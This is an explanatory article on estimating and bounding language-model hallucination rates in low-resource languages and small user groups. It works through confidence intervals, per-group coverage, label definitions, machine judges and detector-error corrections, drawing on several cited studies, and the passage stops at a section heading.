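# Estimating and guaranteeing factual reliability in languages and user groups with few labels

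## What has to be shown for a language with few labels

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that are false or unsupported by the documents a user has supplied. The hallucination rate is the share of units that are hallucinations. A unit can be a whole answer, a single claim inside it, or a token, the word or word fragment that models process one at a time. To measure the rate, evaluators sample outputs and obtain a label for each unit. A label is a trusted judgement, usually from a person, on whether the unit is a hallucination.

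Most of this checking happens in English. A low-resource language has little digital text and few available annotators, so an evaluator who wants a result for Sindhi or Javanese may have only a few dozen labels. The same can happen with a small set of users of a widely spoken language. Here, a group is any language or user subgroup for which someone wants a separate result, and a sparse group is one with few labels. Survey statisticians have dealt with sparse groups since at least the 1970s, when they needed income figures for small places, and AI evaluators have recently begun to adopt their methods.

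### Overall rates and small languages

Developers often publish a single hallucination figure per model. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a GPT-5-generation chart, shows that 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking had at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0% for the older o3. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. Such figures help in comparing models, but each is an average over the mix of languages in its data, so a language with 1% of the traffic has 1% of the weight.

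An assistant's overall hallucination rate changes little even when the rate in a language with 1% of the traffic is very high. Suppose the assistant hallucinates in 10% of its answers in every other language. The overall rate is 10% if the small language also has a rate of 10%, 10.2% if its rate is 30%, and only 10.9% if every answer in it is false. An evaluator who labels 2,000 answers drawn at random from all traffic has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points on the overall rate, which is larger than any of these differences. Narrowing the margin to 0.2 points would take about 86,000 labels, and the evaluator would still not know which language was responsible for a higher rate.

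Gaps of this size do seem to occur. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave five models questions about Wikipedia passages in four languages and used a trained classifier to flag unsupported words in the answers. For Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, the share of answers with at least one flagged word was 3% in English, 6% in German, 13% in Danish and 27% in Icelandic. The plain average of the four is about 12%, which is close to the Danish rate but not to the others. The classifier may exaggerate the gap, since Thoresen and Smart warn that it could wrongly flag more words in lower-resource languages. Findings on which languages fare worst also conflict, and the number of languages a model covers may also matter. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models covering more languages tended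 to hallucinate more.

A share of 1% is not unusual either. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. English made up 61.8% and Japanese 18.0%, and no other language reached 3%. The remaining 93 languages averaged about 0.2% each. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot exchanges. Of the 600, 458 were in English, 11 in Chinese, and one each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. The paper cites an estimate that Arabic speakers make up about 5.2% of the world's internet users. An evaluator who gave each of the 600 conversations one label would have only one label for Arabic.

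Both collections probably overstate the weight of English in commercial products. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest in share of users since July 2023, and each had at least a million active users in June 2026. A language can therefore have a very large number of users and still barely affect the overall rate.

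*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) describes the obvious remedy of reporting results separately for each task, product line or user segment. Anthropic moved in this direction with the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the document on the model's capabilities and safety published with its release. The card assessed, for the first time, the gap in accuracy between English and several low-resource languages. But each separate figure rests on far fewer labels than a combined one, which makes it harder to estimate reliably.

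### An example: language L

Suppose an assistant serves 40 languages, and one of them, L, has 1% of the traffic. An evaluator draws 20 of L's answers at random, about as many as a random sample of 2,000 answers from all traffic would contain. Annotators judge 6 of the 20 to be hallucinated.

The evaluator also has results from other languages, and the rates in those with similar characteristics suggest a rate of about 10% for L. The true rates of individual languages differ from such predictions with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If these differences follow a normal distribution, about two in three languages have a true rate within 4 points of the predicted one.

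| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Languages served | 40 |
| L's share of traffic | 1% |
| Labelled answers in L | 20 |
| Hallucinated answers among them | 6 (30%) |
| Rate for L suggested by other languages | 10% |
| Standard deviation between languages | 4 points |

Random sampling is a substantial assumption. As Kawano and colleagues point out, conversations in a deployed product often reach a human grader because of a complaint or a flag. Twenty answers that users had complained about would be poor evidence about L's ordinary traffic, and increasing the number to two hundred would not remove the selection bias.

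### Four claims about a group

"The assistant is reliable in L" could mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

An *estimate* is a single best figure for L's hallucination rate. It might be 30% if the evaluator uses only L's labels, or closer to 10% if the evaluator also gives weight to the other languages. Statisticians usually judge an estimation method by its typical error across many groups. For instance, *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) compares methods by their squared error averaged over all the subgroups of a dataset. A method with a low average error can still be badly wrong about one group.

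An *upper bound* is a figure that L's rate does not exceed, with a stated level of confidence, such as "at most 15%, with 95% confidence". A person deciding whether to release the assistant in L usually needs an upper bound, and an estimate cannot replace it. If the evaluator's best estimate is 12% but the labels are also compatible with 35%, the evaluator has not shown that the rate is below 15%.

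A *guarantee after filtering* covers only the answers that users see. Developers can give each answer a confidence score and withhold those that score below a threshold. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers in L are false, and that a filter withholds 40 answers, 26 of them false. Users then see 60 answers with 4 errors, a rate of about 7%, while the assistant's error rate in L before filtering is still 30%. The guarantee also doesn't specify how many answers users must see. A threshold so strict that users see only 5 of the 100 answers might satisfy it easily, but few speakers of L would find the assistant useful.

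A *trustworthy probability* attached to each answer lets users decide which answers to rely on. The test is whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 90% of the answers marked 90% likely to be correct should be correct. Passing this test across all languages combined is weak evidence about L, as is an overall hallucination rate, because L contributes few of the answers. If L supplies 1% of the answers marked 90%, and only 70% of those are correct compared with 90.2% in the other languages, the combined figure is still 90%. Accurate probabilities also don't imply a low hallucination rate. An assistant that marked every answer in L as 70% likely to be correct, and was right 70% of the time, would pass the test within L. But 30 in every 100 answers would be false, and the probabilities would not help users tell which.

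### Sampling error, intervals and coverage

Sampling error is how far the rate in a sample differs from the true rate purely because of which answers the evaluator happened to draw. It is large with only 20 labels. If a language's true hallucination rate is 12%, a sample of 20 answers contains 2.4 hallucinated answers on average, but about 8% of samples contain none and another 8% contain five or more. Two careful evaluators could therefore report rates of 0% and 25% for the same language.

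A confidence interval is a range of values for the true rate, which the evaluator calculates from the sample by a fixed procedure. Kawano and colleagues treat the true rate as a fixed quantity and say that a valid interval should contain it at the stated frequency, such as 95%, when the sampling is repeated, while staying as narrow as possible. The 95% therefore describes the procedure and is not the probability that the one interval an evaluator has in practice contains the true rate, since that interval either contains it or doesn't.

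With 40 languages, coverage can be defined for each language or as an average over all of them. Per-group coverage for a language L is the share of intervals that would contain L's true rate if the evaluator repeatedly drew 20 fresh answers in L and computed an interval from each set. Average coverage is the mean of these shares over all 40 languages. A procedure that always captures the true rate in 38 languages and never does in the other two has an average coverage of 38/40, or 95%, but its intervals are useless to speakers of those two languages.

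Real procedures are less extreme, but they do have this weakness. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) formally defines average coverage as a target in its own right, and many methods that combine information across groups are designed to achieve it or something close to it. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (Hoff, 2022) explains that the intervals from such methods tend to contain the truth more often than stated for groups near the average and less often for unusual groups, with a frequency that can approach zero as a group's true value moves away from the rest. These unusual groups are often the ones of most concern, such as low-ability students or counties with high household radon levels. The evaluator cannot look up how L is affected because, as *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018) notes, the coverage for one area depends on that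 area's true value, which is unknown. A direct interval, which uses only the group's own data, can have the same coverage whatever the true value is, but it is usually wider.

In AI evaluation, Fogliato and colleagues found that intervals combining information across subgroups were about 20% narrower on average than direct ones. Their coverage, averaged across all subgroups, mostly stayed at 90% or more, against a target of 95%. Kawano and colleagues likewise report the weighted fraction of domains whose interval contains the true value. Both results are good evidence that the methods work across a benchmark, but much weaker evidence about a particular language that someone has singled out because it looks bad.

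Hoff discusses a related confusion using a test of 20 questions, the same number as L's labels. The average ability of all students who scored 6 is different from the ability of one particular student who did. With enough students, an evaluator can know the average almost exactly, but the one student's ability remains uncertain until that student answers more questions. Similarly, results from thousands of languages could give a precise estimate of the average true error rate among languages with 6 errors in 20, and the evaluator would still be unsure about L's rate.

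### Unlucky or failing

Suppose all 40 languages, including L, have a true error rate of 12%, and the evaluator has 20 labels for each. The probability that a given language shows 6 or more errors, as L did, is 0.026. If the evaluator had chosen L before seeing the results, its 6 errors would be fairly strong evidence of a problem. But across 40 languages, the expected number showing 6 or more errors is 40 × 0.026, or about one, and the chance that at least one does is roughly 65%. An evaluator who picks out the worst-looking language should therefore expect to find a result like L's even when every language has the same true error rate.

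L's labels are also consistent with failure. If L's true rate were 30%, 58% of samples would show 6 or more errors. Exactly 6 errors is about ten times as probable at a true rate of 30% as at 12%. This is evidence that L is failing, but the conclusion also depends on how common failing languages are. If one language in 40 has a rate of 30% and the rest have 12%, the chance that a language with 6 errors is the failing one is about 20%. If four in 40 are failing, the chance is slightly above 50%. The evaluator cannot determine from L's 20 labels which of these situations holds.

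Low observed error rates also deserve some of the same suspicion. A language with a true error rate of 30% shows 3 or fewer errors in about 11% of samples of 20, so the true rate can be as bad as the one feared in L even when the observed rate is 15% or less.

The evaluator can collect more labels, accept a wide interval based on L's own 20, or bring in assumptions and data from elsewhere. Three families of methods treat the uncertainty about L differently. Small-area estimation, the branch of survey statistics concerned with many groups that have few observations each, moves L's noisy 30% towards the 10% suggested by other languages, and so treats much of the excess as chance. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that future outputs meet a stated error rate, assuming that the examples and future cases are exchangeable (roughly, that their order carries no information).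 It does not require an estimate of L's underlying rate. Multicalibration requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies within each of many possibly overlapping groups, including L, although 20 labels allow only a weak check of this for L.

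## Defining a hallucination and collecting the labels

The count of 6 hallucinated answers among L's 20 depends on choices the evaluator made before the annotators started work: what counts as one unit, which text to check it against, how to treat answers such as "I don't know", which questions to use, and who should grade the answers. Any of these choices can change which of two languages looks worse.

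They also make published results hard to compare. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, estimated hallucination rates for 11 open models in 30 languages. The rates ranged from 5.83% of tokens in Sindhi, whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, to 16.81% in Hebrew. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles or with a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Thoresen and Smart, by contrast, found that the rate rose from English to German to Danish to Icelandic for all five of their models, as the amount of training data fell.

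| | Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | Thoresen and Smart |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 30, not including English, Danish or Icelandic | English, German, Danish, Icelandic |
| Models | 11, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters | 5, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters |
| Task | Long answers from memory | Answers from a supplied Wikipedia passage |
| Unit | Token | Token and whole answer |
| Grader | Trained detector | Trained detector |
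| Correction for the detector's errors | Yes | No |

German is the only language in both studies, so both findings could be true. The studies also measured different things, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

### Tokens, claims and whole answers

The token rate is the share of tokens that are hallucinated, and the answer rate is the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination. The two can rank languages differently because answers vary in length. Suppose answers in language A average 300 tokens, of which 6% are hallucinated, and answers in language B average 100 tokens, of which 10% are. B has the higher token rate, but answers average 18 hallucinated tokens in A and 10 in B. Similarly, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled best, and so produced more hallucinated tokens in high-resource languages, although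 the token rate did not vary with length.

Evaluators can also label each claim in an answer separately. If 5% of claims are false, independently of each other, an answer with 4 claims has a 19% chance of containing a false one, and an answer with 12 claims has a 46% chance. Two languages with the same percentage of false claims can therefore have very different percentages of answers that contain one. Labeling claims is useful for a group with few labels because it produces more labels from the same answers. But false claims tend to cluster in answers about subjects the model handles poorly, so 100 claims from 20 answers usually give a less precise estimate than 100 claims from 100 answers.

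In Thoresen and Smart's results, the unit changes the size of the gap between languages. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, the token rate was 17% in Danish and 9% in German, a ratio of about two. The answer rates were 52% and 17%, a ratio of about three. The unit also changes which model looks best in Icelandic, where Cogito-Llama-70B had a lower token rate than Cogito-Qwen-32B (15% against 18%) but a slightly higher answer rate (19% against 18%).

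Models also tend to split words from low-resource languages into more tokens, which Thoresen and Smart warn could inflate the measured rates. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of correct tokens, independently of each other. It would flag at least one token in about 10% of correct answers that are 10 tokens long, and in about 18% if the same answers took 20 tokens in another language. The measured rate for the second language would be almost twice as high, even if every answer in both languages were correct.

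### The reference text

An annotator needs a source to check each unit against. In tests like Thoresen and Smart's, the source is the supplied passage, so a true statement that the model learned elsewhere can count as a hallucination if the passage doesn't support it. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked models to answer from memory and gave a Wikipedia text only to the detector. They count "unverifiable" statements, which the reference neither confirms nor contradicts, as a category of hallucination.

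The less a reference article covers, the more true statements a grader can't verify. If an assistant correctly names a novelist's birthplace in Catalan and in Sindhi, but only the Catalan article mentions it, a strict grader will count a hallucination in Sindhi alone. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues reduced this risk by using only articles of at least 2,000 characters and asking GPT-4 to write questions answerable from the text. They checked 50 questions in each of five languages, and the text contained the answer to 98% of them. But a long answer usually includes other claims, and the references were only the opening summaries of the articles. This bias would raise the measured hallucination rates of languages with short articles, so it can't explain why Sindhi's rate was so low.

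### Answers such as "I don't know"

An assistant that declines to answer hasn't stated anything false, but it hasn't helped the user either. Consider two languages with 100 questions each.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 40 |
| False answers | 20 | 15 |
| "I don't know" | 10 | 45 |
| False answers as a share of all questions | 20% | 15% |
| False answers as a share of attempted questions | 22% | 27% |
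| Anything not correct as a share of all questions | 30% | 60% |

B looks better than A if the evaluator divides false answers by all questions, but worse on either of the other measures. Evaluators use all three in some form. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* counts a short answer as a hallucination whenever it doesn't contain the reference answer, so "I don't know" counts as one. If the rate is measured per token, "I don't know" lowers it by adding to the total number of tokens.

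Repetition can lower a token rate too. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues read 60 answers by one model, Aya-23-8B, in German and Arabic, and found that 5% were "I don't know" and 10% contained repeated words or sentences. They did not check Sindhi answers this way, so Sindhi's low rate could partly come from answers that said very little. If evaluators publish the counts of correct, false and declined answers, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

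### Translated and original questions

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues drew articles at random from each language's own Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write up to two questions about each. This gave 1,998 questions from 1,000 articles in Polish, but only 367 from 186 articles in Hindi. The topics differed between languages, so a higher hallucination rate in one language could simply mean that its questions were harder.

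Translation keeps the questions the same but introduces errors. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* used GPT-4o-mini to translate English facts, such as the capital of a county, into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The research team, which included native speakers of the three South Asian languages, checked 600 translated question-and-answer pairs and judged about 10% of them incorrect. Most of the errors were in the spelling or script of names. Some of the translation systems the team had compared earlier made more serious errors, such as turning the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future", which could cause a model's sensible answer to be marked wrong.

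Spelling also affects the grading. The automatic rule, which looks for the reference answer inside the model's answer, was right in more than 95% of English cases and more than 88% of cases in the other languages. Suppose 10% of answers are false in both English and Hindi, and the rule errs only by rejecting correct answers with an unexpected spelling. If the rule is wrong in 5% of English cases and 12% of Hindi cases, the measured rates of false answers would be 15% and 22%, and the grading would account for the whole gap.

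Translated questions also reflect the interests of the people who wrote the originals. The paper's example is a question about the capital of Irion County, Texas, which few Urdu speakers are likely to ask an assistant. Questions first written in a language are more representative of what its speakers want to know, but they make it harder to separate the difficulty of the language from the difficulty of the topics. An evaluator can use translated questions to compare languages and untranslated ones to estimate the hallucination rate that users experience, without expecting the two results to agree.

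### Drawing answers from real traffic

The most direct way to estimate the rate for L's users is to sample their conversations. In a probability sample, every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection, but the chances don't have to be equal. If the evaluator samples long answers at twice the rate of short ones, giving each short answer twice the weight corrects for the difference. The evaluator can't calculate such weights when answers reach graders through complaints, because nobody knows how likely each answer was to cause one.

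Complaints can easily lead to a false ranking of languages by error rate. Suppose 10% of answers are false in each of two languages. If false answers in the first language are three times as likely as correct ones to reach a grader, 25% of the graded answers in that language will be false. If they are six times as likely in the second, 40% will be false.

Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of biased selection on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated every response they received from several language models on a scale from 1 to 100. With every rating available, they could compare estimates from a sample with the true averages. Participants had also chosen which response to continue the conversation with. The chosen responses averaged 81.7, and the rest averaged 54.1. The researchers drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, and analysed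 them as if they were random. They repeated this 100 times, with separate estimates for 63 groups of responses.

The estimates were biased, and adding labels did not reduce the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Yet when the sample was 5% of the data, the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was selected was only about 0.03 in magnitude, which many evaluators would consider negligible.

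A simplified version shows why more labels don't help: they narrow the interval without correcting the bias. Suppose a third of all responses are chosen ones, so the true average rating is 63.3. With the selection bias from the experiment, samples average about 60.0. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, an interval from 50 labels extends about 7 points either side of the estimate and contains the true average in roughly 84% of samples. An interval from 1,000 labels extends only 1.5 points either side and contains the true average in about 1% of samples.

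A machine judge's scores for the unlabelled responses can make an estimate from a random sample more precise, but they do not solve this problem either. Kawano and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to predict the ratings in PRISM. Its scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by only about 5 points, while the human ratings differed by about 28. The judge's scores therefore contained little information about the difference that made the sample biased.

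### Human graders and machine judges

Human labels are expensive, even in widely spoken languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues spent $4,581 collecting them in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, or about $900 per language. They had trouble finding suitable annotators, and most of those who passed the screening test then left because the task took so much effort. Synthetic labels from GPT-4 cost them about $77 per language. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), a multilingual dataset of hallucinated passages, also uses synthetic labels. GPT-4o marked the false text by comparing each answer with a reference answer and retrieved documents.

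Researchers have checked machine judges mostly in English, where early work found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Of 650 papers that mentioned machine judges, only 33 used them to evaluate outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings, and only one of those combined the verdicts of several judges. The survey warns that researchers tend to trust the judges too much and that evaluations often overstate performance in low-resource languages.

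In *Multi-Hall-SA*, Ralethe and Buys (2026) measured how much worse models become at spotting errors outside English. They took statements from South African government websites in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet insert the same error, such as a wrong date or department, into each language version. Native or near-native speakers checked a sample. Four open models then classified 3,500 statements per language, half of them false. The results therefore show how well models detect hallucinations, not how often they hallucinate in these languages.

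The best model, Gemma 3, had an F1 score of 86 in English, 78 in isiXhosa and 71 in Sepedi. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged statements that are false, with recall, the share of false statements that the model flags. A perfect score is 100.) On average, the four models scored about 9 points lower in isiXhosa than in English and 16 points lower in Sepedi. They missed 21.67% of the false statements they had caught in English, and flagged 4.73% of the true statements they had judged correctly in English.

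Machine judges can make answers in low-resource languages look more or less accurate than they are, depending on how common false answers are. Suppose a judge makes no mistakes in English and has these two error rates in Sepedi. If 500 of 1,000 answers are false, it misses about 108 of them and wrongly flags about 24 of the others, so it reports a rate of 42% instead of 50%. If only 100 are false, it misses about 22 but wrongly flags 43, so it reports 12% instead of 10%. The two kinds of error cancel when about 18% of answers are false. A benchmark in which half the statements are false can therefore suggest the opposite bias from the one an evaluator would find in ordinary traffic.

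When Ralethe and Buys gave the judge relevant facts from a knowledge base, F1 rose by 13 points in the South African languages and 6 points in English, which cut the gap between them by more than half. They describe this as an upper limit, since retrieval would be less reliable in practice. Errors in the names of people and organisations were the hardest to catch without these facts, and numerical errors were the easiest, so a judge's reliability also depends on the kinds of mistakes the assistant makes.

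*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* has a more encouraging result. Its detectors lost much less accuracy in low-resource languages than the models answering the questions did. The best detectors were small classifiers that read the answering model's internal activity. But classifiers trained only on English worked poorly in other languages, and they needed training examples from the language itself to do well. The study had about 2,000 such examples per language for each factual task, labelled by the automatic matching rule. An evaluator with 20 labels in L could not train a detector this way.

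Human labels contain errors too. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, with 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Ralethe and Buys report an average of 0.83, but their annotators were confirming errors of a known type, which is easier than searching a long answer for errors that may not be there. In the study by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, annotators who had to search for errors agreed more with GPT-4 than with one another.

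### Correcting for a detector's errors

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did not take their detector's output at face value. They used this formula:

rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Multiplying the number of flagged tokens by the detector's precision estimates how many are real hallucinations. Dividing by its recall then accounts for the hallucinations it missed. For example, suppose the detector flags 10,000 of 100,000 German tokens. On German text with human labels, its precision was 58.19% and its recall 74.06%. About 5,819 of the flagged tokens should therefore be real hallucinations. Dividing 5,819 by 0.7406 gives about 7,857 hallucinated tokens in total, an estimated rate of 7.9%.

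The hard part is estimating the detector's precision and recall in each language. To measure them in all 30 languages, the researchers had GPT-4 write passages and insert hallucinations into them. They obtained human labels for the same kind of passage in only five languages. In those five, the detector did much worse against the human labels than against GPT-4's. The last two columns below show the hallucination rate that each set of labels would imply if the detector flagged 10% of tokens in every language.

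| Language | F1, synthetic labels | F1, human labels | Rate, synthetic labels | Rate, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 82.5 | 61.6 | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Chinese | 69.7 | 58.7 | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| German | 89.5 | 65.0 | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| Russian | 89.1 | 65.5 | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Turkish | 86.4 | 72.5 | 10.7% | 11.9% |

The estimated rates change less than the F1 scores because the formula uses only the ratio of precision to recall, and both fell in every language. But the ranking of languages still changes. For Llama-3-8B, the study estimated a rate of 11.8% for both Turkish and Russian with the synthetic labels, but 13.2% for Turkish and 10.0% for Russian with the human labels.

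Another weakness of the formula is that precision depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector catches 70% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones. Its precision is 91% on test passages where 30% of tokens are hallucinated. On real answers where only 5% are, it flags 6.35% of tokens, and using the 91% precision from the test passages in the formula gives an estimated hallucination rate of 8.2%. An evaluator can avoid this error by using the false-alarm rate instead of precision, as epidemiologists do with imperfect medical tests. Subtracting 3% from 6.35% and dividing by the difference between 70% and 3% gives the correct 5%. The error could be large here because annotators marked nearly four hallucinated spans per passage in the human-labelled set, probably far more than ordinary answers contain.

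### From five languages to thirty

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues justify using synthetic labels for the other 25 languages by comparing estimates from synthetic and human labels in the five languages that have both. Across three models, the correlation was 0.83. This is weaker support than it seems, because there are only 15 pairs of estimates and both estimates in a pair use the same count of flagged tokens. For any one language, the rate from human labels is the rate from synthetic labels multiplied by a constant, which ranges from about 0.75 in German to 1.12 in Turkish. Much of the correlation would therefore exist even if the synthetic labels contained no information about the detector's real accuracy. A correlation also can't reveal an error in the overall level, since doubling every estimate in one set would leave it at 0.83.

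The human labels were not fully independent of GPT-4 either. Candidates had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4's labels on ten examples to take part. For the 50 passages that all five annotators in a language had labelled, the researchers kept the labels of whichever annotator agreed with GPT-4 most. Both steps probably make the synthetic labels look more accurate than they are. The inserted errors may also have been easier to find than natural ones, because annotators thought 46.5% of them were unlikely to fool a reader.

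All five languages are high-resource, and the detector behaved similarly in them, with a ratio of precision to recall between 1.04 and 1.25 on the synthetic labels. In Hebrew, recall was only 33% and the ratio was 2.5. The published Hebrew rate of 16.81% therefore implies that the detector flagged only about 6.7% of tokens. In Sindhi, the ratio was 1.2, which implies that it flagged about 4.9%. If Hebrew had the same ratio as Sindhi, its estimated rate would be about 7.9%, so most of the gap between the highest and lowest languages in the study comes from the correction.

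The correction for Hebrew may still be right, because the detector missed two thirds of the hallucinations that GPT-4 had inserted. But the result is very sensitive to that figure. If the detector caught 60% of the hallucinations in natural Hebrew answers, the rate would be about 9%. If synthetic labels were no more misleading in Hebrew and Sindhi than in the five tested languages, Hebrew's rate would be between about 13% and 19% and Sindhi's between 4% and 7%, and the order would not change. The study has no human labels that could show whether this is the case.

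The choice of languages also limits the finding that resources don't matter. The researchers left out languages such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because GPT-4 and other leading models wrote them too badly to produce test data. Models may well hallucinate most in these languages, so the lack of a correlation among the remaining 30 is only weak evidence that a language like L is safe.

The evidence on Icelandic has the opposite weakness. Thoresen and Smart did not correct for their detector's mistakes, and they report its accuracy only for Danish and German, where it was about 90% on synthetic errors. But they found a large gap between Gemma-3-12B-IT's rates in Icelandic (27%) and English (3%). If the true Icelandic rate were also 3%, the detector would have to be wrongly flagging about a quarter of correct Icelandic answers. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the model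 strays from the supplied text more often in Icelandic.

For L, the evaluator could measure the detector's recall directly, but only on the 6 hallucinated answers among the 20 labelled ones. If the detector catches 4 of them, the estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 96%. Since the formula divides by recall, the corrected rate at the low end of that interval is more than four times the rate at the high end.

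## What a language's own labels can prove

The direct estimate of L's hallucination rate is the share of its own 20 labeled answers that are hallucinated, or 30%. This estimate requires no assumptions about the other 39 languages and is not systematically too high or too low, but the evaluator also needs to know which true rates are compatible with 6 errors in 20.

### The exact interval

If the labels are independent, the number of errors in 20 answers follows a binomial distribution, so the evaluator can calculate how probable any count is at any true rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, uses these probabilities directly. Its lower end is the rate at which 6 or more errors would occur in 2.5% of samples, and its upper end is the rate at which 6 or fewer would. For L, these are 11.9% and 54.3%. For x errors in n labels, the general formulas use quantiles of the beta distribution,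 which most statistical software can calculate:

lower end = 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper end = 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

Someone who needs only an upper bound can assign the whole 5% risk of error to that bound. L's labels then show, with 95% confidence, that L's rate is at most 51%.

Textbooks often give a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate. For L it runs from 10% to 50%, close to the exact interval, but it fails badly when errors are rare. If none of the 20 answers is hallucinated, the normal interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly rules out any hallucination in L, while the exact interval runs from 0% to 17%. At a true rate of 5%, 36% of samples of 20 contain no errors, so the normal interval contains the true rate in only 64% of samples instead of 95%.

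Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found such failures on a real benchmark of 20 questions about tool use. Some normal intervals had zero width, and others included impossible accuracies. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also did poorly. For example, if all 20 answers are correct, every resample is all correct too, so the interval has zero width.

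The exact interval is the safer basis for a guarantee about one language because it has at least 95% coverage at every true error rate. It is also cautious. At a true rate of 12%, it contains that rate in more than 99% of samples of 20. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide and prefer either the Wilson interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand. Both run from about 15% to 52% for L. But their simulations drew true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%, so they measured average coverage, and the Wilson interval does worse at some rates. If the true rate is 0.8%, the Wilson interval contains it in only 85% of samples of 20, because a single error raises the interval's lower end above 0.8%.

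### How many error-free labels are enough

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that the hallucination rate in a language is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance that n independent answers were all correct would be 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59, and it is smaller if the true rate is higher. So 59 labeled answers with no errors are enough for an upper bound of 5% with 95% confidence. In general, the evaluator needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − limit) labels, or roughly 3 divided by the limit.

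| Upper bound on the rate | Error-free labels, one language | Error-free labels per language, 40 languages jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 42 |
| 10% | 29 | 64 |
| 5% | 59 | 131 |
| 1% | 299 | 666 |

Even if all 20 of L's answers had been correct, the evaluator could only have claimed a rate below about 14%.

The last column is for an evaluator who wants to be 95% confident that all 40 bounds are correct. Suppose every language had a true rate of 5% and the evaluator labelled 59 answers in each. Each language would have a 4.8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passed would be 86%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% risk by the number of languages, giving 0.125% for each. The chance of any false pass is then at most 40 × 0.125%, or 5%, whether or not the results in different languages are related. Assuming independent samples allows a slightly less strict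 formula, but this only reduces the labels needed per language from 131 to 130.

The correction also applies to L's interval if the evaluator noticed L only because it looked worst. Dividing the risk by 40 gives an exact interval of about 6% to 68% for 6 errors out of 20. This interval includes the 10% that the other languages suggest, but the uncorrected one does not.

Requiring error-free labels is hard on good systems. An assistant with a true rate of 2%, well below the 5% limit, has only a 30% chance of producing 59 correct answers in a row (0.98⁵⁹). For 131 answers the chance is 7%, so if all 40 languages had a rate of 2%, only about three would be expected to pass. Allowing a few errors helps, but it takes more labels:

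| Errors allowed | Labels needed for a 5% bound | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |
| 6 | 234 | 81% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before labelling. An evaluator who plans for 59 labels, finds one error and then continues to 93 gives the assistant two chances to pass. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 5% would then pass at least one of the two tests 7.5% of the time, instead of 5% or less.

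These numbers also assume independent labels. If the evaluator takes 59 claims from 15 answers, and the claims in each answer are either all true or all false, there are effectively only 15 labels, and the upper bound is 18% instead of 5%. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated related questions, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size. Annotators' mistakes also raise the bound. If annotators catch only 80% of hallucinations, the upper bound from 59 clean labels is about 6.3%. When these conditions hold, evaluators can use the same binomial calculation to test certified thresholds for filtering answers.

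### Adding a machine judge

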